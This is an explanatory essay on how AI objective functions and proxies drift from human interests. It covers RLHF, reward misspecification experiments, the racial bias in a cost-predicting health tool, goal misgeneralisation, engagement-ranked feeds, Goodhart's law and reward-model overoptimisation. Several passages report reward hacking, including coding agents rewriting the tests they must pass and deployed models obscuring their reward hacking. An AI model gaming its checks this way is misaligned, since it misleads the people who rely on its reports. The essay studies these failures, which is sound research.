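# The gap between an AI system's objective and human interests, and the risk of relying on systems without understanding it

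## What an objective function is and whose interests it should serve

Engineers build most of today's AI systems by optimisation. They choose a numerical score, called the objective function, and a computer adjusts the system step by step to make the score as good as it can. The score stands in for something people want, such as a correct diagnosis or a useful answer. It is nearly always an approximation, because what people want is hard to measure and often hard to put into words. AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and much of its work concerns the gap between what the score rewards and what serves human interests. This gap matters more because people often cannot see it. They act on a system's output without redoing the work behind it, and many lack the knowledge to tell a good output from one that merely scores well.

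### Scores and optimisers

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes an objective function as a measure of how well a model achieves a goal that a human has specified. Training minimizes loss or cost functions, which count errors, and maximizes reward functions, which count successes. In both cases, it gradually adjusts the model's parameters, a large set of numbers, to improve the score. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) gives the example of a program that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, a dog is labelled 0 and a cat 1, and training adjusts the parameters to turn those numbers into the right digit with as little error as possible. The calculation refers only to agreement with labels that somebody attached to the pictures, not to cats as such.

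A route planner is a simpler optimiser that does no learning. It calculates how long each possible route takes and returns the fastest. Suppose the main road takes 24 minutes and a narrow street past a primary school takes 23, just as lessons end. A planner that only minimises minutes returns the narrow street, though the driver might gladly have taken an extra minute to avoid the school. It would still choose the faster route if the saving were one second or if there were three schools on the way, because anything left out of the score has zero weight. A better search would not help, because the planner already found the fastest route. A penalty for passing schools would fix this case, but the planner would still ignore tolls and unlit roads.

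The true objective is what the driver actually wants, a reasonably quick and safe trip that does not endanger children. The proxy is travel time in minutes, which the planner can measure and optimises instead. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call a reward misspecified when it does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true objective. By that definition, a crude proxy can be harmless. Travel time works well as long as the quickest route is also the one the driver would have picked, but nobody can check the ranking in advance for every case. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds that optimising a proxy that is almost right may still produce a disastrous result by the standard of the true objective.

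The worry that a machine's objective may differ from what people want predates modern machine learning. The mathematician Norbert Wiener raised it in a December 1959 lecture, published in *Science* the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. If a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to step in, he wrote, people need to be certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they truly want and not just a colourful imitation of it. He did not think an off switch would be enough, because the operator also needs information that shows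 when to use it, and automation tends to take away the operator's understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions.

Economists and anthropologists have encountered the same problem in human institutions. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". According to FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, this wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an article on the auditing of British universities.

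### The objectives in training a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, is trained in several rounds, and the scoring method changes from one round to the next.

Training begins with text, mostly from the web, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. Training lowers the average loss, so it favors truth and usefulness only as far as they help prediction. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with only this training supplied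 George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties, which resembles a web page but is a poor answer.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest record of the next steps. It describes how a team at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method that OpenAI soon reused for ChatGPT. The team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. This round used about 13,000 prompts. The loss is still the next-token loss, but it now applies only to the answer, not the question, so training optimises for resemblance to the contractors' answers.

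The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a second model, the reward model, to these rankings. The reward model gives each output a single score. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, uses the scores a and b of two outputs to predict that a rater will prefer the first with probability 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)). This probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 73 per cent when the first is one point higher. Training makes these predictions of raters' choices more accurate, so the reward model lowers its loss by predicting a rater's mistakes just as it does by predicting sound judgements.

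In the last step the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, this time without any human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, a method of trial and error that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, adjusted the language model's parameters. In its standard form the quantity to maximise is:

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

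The distance measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved since this step began. The engineers choose β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to where it started, with less freedom to change in ways that increase reward. Lambert explains that this restraint is needed because the reward signal is "at best a proxy objective". The whole procedure, from ratings through the reward model to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

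The training worked well by the measures that Ouyang and colleagues used. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3, the model it started from, 85 per cent of the time, and they also preferred a version with a hundredth of the parameters to GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But these figures measure approval, which the training also optimised, so they cannot show a gap between approval and anything else. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, the rate of made-up information fell from 41 to 21 per cent. This is better evidence that users benefited, because a reader can check an answer against the text.

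Since 2024 developers have also rewarded models for passing automatic checks, in which a program runs the model's code against tests or compares its final answer to a maths problem with the known solution. Lambert and his co-workers used about 10,000 prompts of this sort for their model Tülu 3. DeepSeek then used the method at scale for its R1 model, with 147,000 hours of chip time compared with 2.8 million for the initial training on text, and the share has grown since. This training optimises for passing the check, and Wang and colleagues point out that a checker of final answers gives a careful derivation and a lucky guess the same reward. Developers also replace human raters with AI judges, in which case the target becomes one model's approximation of human judgement. For several recent models, developers have trained separate specialists, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek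 V4, and merged them into one model at the end. Speaking of *the* objective of a current chatbot is therefore a simplification, because its behaviour results from a series of scores, each a proxy for something slightly different.

### Four meanings of "what people want"

An AI system's output can be judged by whether the user chooses it, approves of it, endorses it on reflection or benefits from it, and these measures can disagree. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for an essay due the next morning. The chatbot offers an outline or a finished essay, and the student takes the essay and gives it a thumbs-up. A month later, in an exam on the same subject, the student may wish they had taken the outline. Being able to write an essay is probably good for the student, whether or not they ever think so.

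Of the four, people's choices are the easiest to record, and economists, who call them revealed preferences, have studied them longest. Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, doubts that they deserve much authority. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction or because they discount the future too steeply. Some of their preferences are malicious. People who have had little may also have learned to want little, so a system that serves their choices would preserve their deprivation. Inferring preferences from choices is also technically difficult, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and selecting among them requires an assumption about how rational people are. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the everyday example of someone clicking a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values, and reports an emerging consensus that revealed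 preferences are not enough.

RLHF collects raters' approval of a system's outputs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) observes that raters do not usually answer as end users. They judge whether an output meets criteria such as helpfulness or truthfulness, and they can approve of an output they would not want for themselves. Approval also depends on the question. In a hypothetical case from the paper, most users say they would personally enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, but their answer may change if they are asked what would be best given legal and moral considerations.

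Reflective endorsement, which Gabriel discusses as informed preference, means what people would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. This standard removes errors caused by haste and missing information. But nobody can observe what people would want under those conditions, so someone has to decide how to correct the preferences they actually show. The standard also does not rule out self-harm because, as Hume argued, full information and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people also change their values without becoming better informed, which leaves it unclear whether their earlier or later values should count. A system that optimises for current preferences may even change them, which is a concern if the system scores higher when people are easier to please.

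A person's good includes things like health, security, education, autonomy and close relationships. Gabriel thinks that disagreement about this core is fairly narrow, and that a system serving it would at least not assist in self-harm. But he objects that people are not entitled to everything that is in their interest. Stealing may be in someone's interest, for example, but a machine should not do it for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would be wary for another reason. In their account, a good assistant helps a person facing a hard choice to make an informed decision and stays neutral on which option is best, without trying to optimise anyone's life.

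The four also differ in how hard they are to measure. A company can log billions of choices, and measuring approval takes a contractor's time. Measuring reflective endorsement would mean going back to people much later, and they might not be able to answer. Benefit may take years to appear, and by then it may have many other causes. Training signals come mostly from choice and approval because these are easier to measure, but no philosopher discussed here defends either as the right target by itself.

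Philosophers disagree about what an AI system's objective should be. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single reward score for narrow jobs such as planning a trip, where people readily trade comfort against time. They think a general assistant should instead aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, using preferences only as evidence of what those standards are, and that RLHF already works partly in this way. Gabriel favours moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Both proposals describe the true objective better than clicks do, but they still require a proxy because somebody has to turn the standard into a score.

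### Users, companies and third parties

So far, only the user's wishes have counted. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) criticizes alignment research for tending to concentrate on a single human operator in this way. Even the route planner involves more people. The driver wants a good trip, the company behind the app wants revenue, and the families on the narrow street, who never installed the app, want less traffic.

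The interests of social media companies and their users can differ widely. Rudner and Toner describe how Facebook and YouTube train recommendation systems to maximise engagement, measured by time on the site or the chance of a click, and how disinformation and extremist content can engage some users very well. They suppose that the companies really wanted engagement without radicalisation. A system could achieve that and still take up more of a user's evening than the user would endorse, so a system that perfectly matches its designer's intentions may not serve the people who use it.

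Third parties have the weakest position, since they neither write the objective nor use the system. Amazon developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired before. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". This error disadvantaged applicants who had no part in choosing how they were scored, though Rudner and Toner note that it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice. Gabriel also asks whether the interests of animals and people not yet born should count.

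One proposal is to add everybody's interests together. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives this some support. It shows that if every person and the AI system satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and the system prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The theorem does not determine the weights, which are largely what political disputes are about. Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal. RLHF in effect pools the raters' rankings by a voting rule, the Borda count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that a model trained this way will almost certainly cause harm if most raters do not notice an anti-semitic trope. They suggest giving more weight to the people a harm would affect, or in the copyright case giving the copyright holders a veto.

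They also doubt that any developer able to build a very powerful system would make it impartial. Even companies with a public mission need to raise capital and must obey the laws of their home countries. A company has commercial reasons to care about its users, or at least about keeping them. Whether its system's objective includes other people's interests depends largely on whether law or public pressure gives the company a reason to include them.

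## How an objective can miss what people want

A developer can decide whose interests a system should serve and still build one that serves something else. Rudner and Toner distinguish between what the designer wants, the objective the designer writes down, and what the system does once people use it. Many gaps arise when the designer writes the objective, because the designer may leave something out, weigh things wrongly, substitute an easier measure, or measure in too few places. A better objective would close these gaps, but it would not help if training on a correct objective produces a system that pursues some other goal, or if the objective matches exactly what a company wants and the company's users want something different.

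### Errors in the written objective

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) named three ways a proxy objective can differ from what people want and tested them in simulations. They give the example of a city that wants short commutes and also gentle acceleration, which keeps emissions down. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the right terms but weights them wrongly, for example by penalising acceleration too little. In an *ontological* error, the proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, as when the city wants less congestion and rewards high average speed instead of short commutes. In a *scope* error, the proxy measures only part of the domain. If the city monitors speed only on its highways, a system can improve the figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

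An objective can also leave out something people value, as the route planner's left out the school. Leaving something out has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, but a designer usually can't fix it just by raising the weight, because nobody thought of the missing term or nobody could measure it.

Pan and colleagues built four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent (the program in training) controlled a few self-driving cars among simulated human drivers. In an epidemic model based on Austin, Texas, it tightened, relaxed or kept social distancing rules each day. In a medical simulator, it dosed insulin for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the Atari game Riverraid, it flew a plane over a river. The team wrote nine faulty proxies, trained agents on them by reinforcement learning, and measured the true reward. They repeated this with increasingly large neural networks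 to see whether more capable agents did more damage.

| Environment | True objective | Proxy | Error | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Same | Rewards average speed | Ontological | Sudden fall |
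| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near a merge | Scope | Sudden fall |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Counts health cost too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Epidemic | Same | Ignores political cost | Ontological (also an omission) | Sudden fall |
| Riverraid | Points, smooth movement | Counts smoothness too little | Misweighting | No fall |
| Riverraid | Points | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No fall |
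| Insulin | Low cost of treatment | Low medical risk | Ontological | Fall, not sudden |

The clearest failure came from rewarding average speed where cars merge onto a highway. Small networks learned to merge by slowing the other traffic slightly, but larger ones kept their own car stopped on the ramp. Cars already on the highway greatly outnumbered those waiting, so the average speed rose even though the people on the ramp were stuck. In the simulated epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions before hospitals showed signs of trouble. This kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low, but a real government might have faced unrest over rules that seemed to have no cause.

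The insulin result depends on whose objective counts as the true one. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Pan and colleagues took the side of a patient who struggles to pay, though one with generous insurance might prefer the proxy objective.

The true reward fell under five of the nine proxies, and under four of these it fell suddenly at some network size. Misweighting did harm in one case out of four and ontological errors in three out of four, though nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rate. In one seemingly harmless case, a Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, larger networks did no damage but longer training eventually did. Proxy and true reward usually stayed strongly correlated, even where optimising the proxy lowered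 the true reward, so a close match in past data gives a designer weak grounds for trusting a proxy. The networks were small and learned single tasks from scratch. The study's lasting contribution is its vocabulary and this warning about correlation.

Automatic tests for computer code are prone to scope errors. If the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests try five lists, a program that stores the five answers will pass. Wang and colleagues describe such checks as objective but narrow. They also list test rewriting among the known forms of reward hacking by coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own. More tests would catch the program with stored answers, but they wouldn't stop an agent that can edit the tests. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) reports that deployed language models reward hack in coding and obscure the fact.

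### Medical cost in place of medical need

Some American patients with complex illnesses get more help, such as dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of one widely used tool, which outsiders can rarely get. They compared its scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

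The tool reads a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, and predicts their total medical costs for the next year. For the programme, the hospital automatically picked out patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the top 5 per cent of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

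The programme, however, was meant for people who needed care. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. Yet Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to earlier research on obstacles such as transport and inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients. People who receive less care cost less, so an accurate forecast of cost will rank them as healthier than they are.

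To estimate the effect, a simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used knowledge of how ill patients turned out to be, which no forecast can match. A more realistic test kept the data and the training method and changed only the quantity to predict. With total cost as the target, 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group were Black. Predicting avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays, raised this to 21.0 per cent, and predicting active chronic conditions raised it to 26.7 per cent. However, predicting chronic conditions was less effective at identifying patients with high costs. The highest-risk group then accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared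 with 16.5 per cent when total cost was the target.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum, the tool's maker, called the conclusions "misleading" because health systems consider much besides cost when they select patients. Doctors made the final choices at the hospital, and 19.2 per cent of the patients who enrolled were Black. Random selection within each band of scores would have given 18.3 per cent, so the doctors' judgement changed little, and a difference that small could be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health within each band would have given 26.9 per cent.

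The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent. A better objective largely fixed the problem in this case, but somebody first had to compare the scores with actual illness. The tool would have kept passing the usual check, which was whether it predicted cost well.

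### A correct objective and a different learned goal

Training selects a system by its score on the training examples, and more than one goal may score well there. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, as its designers intended. But the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. When the team moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

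*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines goal misgeneralisation as cases where a system is still capable of the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour fits a different goal. This excludes cases where the system simply stops working. The paper describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order and trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the bot with one that took a wrong order, the agent followed it and was penalised repeatedly, even though it could observe its own reward. It would have scored about zero by standing still, so its competence made the result worse.

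*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats this as distinct from a badly specified goal and notes that a system can suffer from both. Arguably, though, the training levels are part of the specification, and designers who never moved the coin never told the agent which of two things they wanted. Langosco and colleagues' results give this view some support. They greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, without changing the reward. But this remedy requires designers to know which two things coincide in their data, and a realistic task may contain thousands of coincidences.

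Success rates may not reveal the problem either, because an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), found that an agent trained in the standard way still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels with the coin moved. A baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference could come just from avoiding lava and monsters.

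Language models can generalise wrongly from examples in a prompt, without any further training. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model asks the user for each value before answering. When they asked it for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Every example had contained a question, and the model behaved as if its goal were to ask at least one. They also count InstructGPT as a case of wrong generalisation. Its developers intended it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it behaved as if its goal were to be informative, even when the information was harmful.

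It is hard to predict which goal a system will learn. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more in their own mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of various shapes and colours, most of them first on one object and then on another, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features of the first goal, even when the second goal did not share them, and reversing the order of training could change the result considerably.

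The choices still followed a pattern. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back for testing, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would pick more often. They also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. So far the evidence comes from agents choosing between coloured shapes in mazes. If something similar holds for chatbots, which also go through several stages of training, developers might one day be able to forecast the goals a training plan will produce.

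### An objective that serves the company

A feed ranked by engagement can do what its company intends and still serve its users badly. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or staying on a post for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave users what they said they wanted.

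In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Users rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which feed each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like it. The comparison with the chronological feed matters because it accounts for whom people had chosen to follow, which many earlier studies did not do.

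Overall, users rated the engagement feed slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary). But they rated its selection of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility to political opponents, by 0.24, and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents. Most of these effects are small. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement feed made people spend more time on the platform, even though users said they wanted its political tweets less.

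Twitter's managers may have wanted satisfied users and taken engagement as a sign of satisfaction. In that case they chose the wrong measure, and a better one would also serve the company. If they instead wanted people to spend time on the platform, the objective matched their aim and the engineers had nothing to fix. The audit can't settle which is true because it measured feeds, not intentions. The remedy depends on the answer, because a company will usually correct its own mistake once it learns of it, but it needs an outside reason to give up something that benefits it.

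What users say they want is also an imperfect standard. Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by that person's stated preferences, and the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. Almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by political opponents, and hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The feed that users asked for might therefore reinforce what they already believed. But the pool of tweets was tiny and half of it came from the engagement ranking, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil ones by political opponents.

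The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the audit looked only at single moments. Other researchers changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months and found no significant effect on how users felt about the opposing party. The audit is therefore better evidence of a gap between what users engage with and what they say they want than of lasting harm to users or politics.

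### When a proxy is safe to use

Every designer uses a proxy, and many proxies do good. Schools learn something from test scores, and people who count their steps may well become healthier. So a proxy isn't bad just because it is imperfect. The philosopher Neth accepts this and asks when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

The model that Neth uses represents the world as a set of features, such as happiness and beauty, that compete for limited resources. The true utility depends on all of them, but the proxy depends on only some. In the simplest example, happiness x and beauty y count equally, so the true utility is x + y, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, with neither feature below zero. The best choice is about 3.32 of each, a total of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness will raise x to about 4.25 and let y fall to zero. The resulting total of 4.25 is a loss for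 a society that began with 3 of each, but a slight gain for one that began with 2 of each.

Neth calls the first society's loss of 1.75 the actual proxy loss because it compares the outcome with the starting point. The ideal proxy loss, 2.39 here, compares the outcome with the best one possible. If discovering and pursuing the true objective would itself cause a loss greater than 2.39, it is better to use the proxy, even though it misses the best outcome.

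The general argument builds on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's 2020 theorem that fully optimising a proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its lowest possible value. Neth adds two conditions under which this is harmful. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best attainable states all keep at least one left-out feature above its minimum, so maximising the proxy misses the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, some left-out feature is above its minimum today and every attainable state that minimises it would be worse than today, so maximising the proxy is worse than doing nothing. For example, a university department that maximises its number of publications will eventually publish variations of the same paper, and if significance matters enough, no number of papers makes up for its loss.

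Neth finds both conditions plausible for most things people care about, and so argues mainly against optimising proxies. Under the same model, optimising a proxy can still be safe, for example when the outcome that scores highest on it is also good by the true standard. In Riverraid, the planes that avoided shooting survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so the odd proxy did no harm. The proxy and the true standard have to match at the extremes that optimisation reaches, and Pan and colleagues' correlations show that a match in ordinary cases does not guarantee this.

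A floor under the features left out of the score also limits the damage. The second society gained only because beauty could not fall below zero and started close to it. A law or fixed rule can set a floor, such as a ban on routing traffic past schools at certain hours, provided someone knows which feature needs protecting. Rudner and Toner thought in 2021 that narrow, well-bounded uses of machine learning were unlikely to cause major harm, partly because people would detect most errors quickly. These conditions offer no protection if the system has learned a goal different from its written objective, or if the true utility in the calculation is the company's rather than its users'.

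Where neither condition holds, a proxy may still be safe if people optimise it for a while and stop when things get worse. Neth considers this plausible for public policy and for AI systems that allow people to switch them off. People would need to know whether the true objective is rising or falling, without measuring it exactly. Even that can be hard, because the effects may be delayed and things may get worse for unrelated reasons. At the hospital, doctors reviewed the cost-based scores patient by patient and still enrolled nearly the same share of Black patients as random selection within each band of scores would have.

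## Why stronger optimisation turns a small gap into a loss

The harm a gap does depends on where it is widest. Suppose a proxy scores every possible output within 3 points of its true worth, on a scale of 100. If the best output is truly worth 80, the proxy gives it at least 77. The optimiser picks the output with the highest score, so its choice also scores at least 77 and is truly worth at least 74. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general rule that if the error is never larger than ε, the output chosen by optimising the proxy is worth at most 2ε less than the best available one, however strong the search. The rule no longer applies if people know only that the error is small on the outputs they have tested. A stronger search reaches untested outputs, and the ones the proxy overrates most are the most likely to get the highest scores.

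### Four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the failures behind Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, which differ in whether a higher score still brings a better result.

*Regressional* Goodhart happens because the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The players are less skilled than their height suggested, because height is only part of what makes a good player. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a formula for a proxy that equals the true value plus independent noise. If the true value and the noise both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same variance, each extra point on the proxy brings half a point of true value on average. The optimiser gets less true value than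 the proxy score suggests, but a higher score is still better.

Noise can do more damage when some estimates are much noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, compares five actions worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by $2, and five actions that each lose $20, with estimates typically off by $100. Every estimate is right on average, but an optimiser that takes the highest one will choose a losing action about nine times in ten. A wider search makes the result worse here. The optimiser would choose a losing action about four times in ten with only one action of each kind, and almost every time with fifty of each.

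In *extremal* Goodhart, the proxy tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The reward model learns to favour length, so a language model optimised against it writes answers longer than any in the training data, even though the extra length no longer helps. The researchers had seen models trained this way write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Embedded Agency* calls this mechanism harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system gets stronger.

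*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines *causal* Goodhart roughly as the case where the proxy and the goal are correlated but raising the proxy does not raise the goal. For example, long answers may be better on average only because informative answers need more words. Padding an answer would then make it longer but no more informative.

In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody manipulates the measure. If regulators require a bank to hold capital reserves of 3 per cent under an exact definition, its accountants will rearrange the balance sheet to meet it, and the figure will become a worse measure of whether the bank is sound. An AI system can also manipulate its measure. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could. Some coding agents have since done it by rewriting the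 tests they are supposed to pass.

Whether optimisation ends in disappointment or loss depends heavily on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a proxy that equals the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only very weakly. But if huge errors are more common than equally huge differences in true value, the highest scores come mostly from error. Among the options with those scores, the proxy and the goal are negatively correlated, so a higher score tends to mean a worse result. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that are not independent of the goal, and identifies a benign case in which optimisation remains useful. Even a large error is harmless if it is the same for every answer, because the proxy still ranks the answers correctly,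 as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out.

### Measurements on language models

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how a language model's true score changes as the model is optimised against a proxy. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the team used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and used them as proxies.

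They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no further training: the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, so a larger n means a stronger search. Under both methods the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. The team measured how far the model's behaviour had moved by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

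best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

α describes the early gain and β the later damage, and both depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The team chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Proxies with more parameters or more training data allowed larger gains before the decline. A larger language model did not overoptimise more, though the team tried only two sizes.

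One riddle from the experiment was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the proxy picked "A sponge". With a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score and a much lower gold score. With 30,000, it picked a pothole that lets in water and damages passing vehicles, and the gold model rated this above the sponge. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The riddle also shows a limit of the experiment, which compared one model's judgement with another's and so could not detect mistakes in the gold model.

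*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, and found a curve of the same shape.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) asked how much later the peak comes when a proxy is trained on more data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they recorded the largest true gain that best-of-n sampling achieved, with n up to 8,192. This gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If it were exactly proportional, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40 per cent. For the smallest proxy, growth with the logarithm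 itself fits almost as well, but that is also very slow, and faster kinds of growth fit far worse.

In Aouad and colleagues' mathematical model, this happens because a set of comparisons contains limited information about which answers are good. Once optimisation has used up that information, moving further from the starting model cannot bring more true gain. They conclude that the permitted divergence from the starting model should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing it faster risks overoptimisation, and increasing it more slowly wastes some of the data. They have not yet tested the rule with human raters or by training a language model with reinforcement learning.

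Researchers don't need a gold model when a task has known answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 between the 15th and 45th training steps, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50 to 33 per cent. On a larger set of 320 examples, its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points during training. Its answers came to include more citations and legal jargon, and grew by an average of 86 words. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent received partial credit for answers that were nearly right. Its training reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly right answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 per cent.

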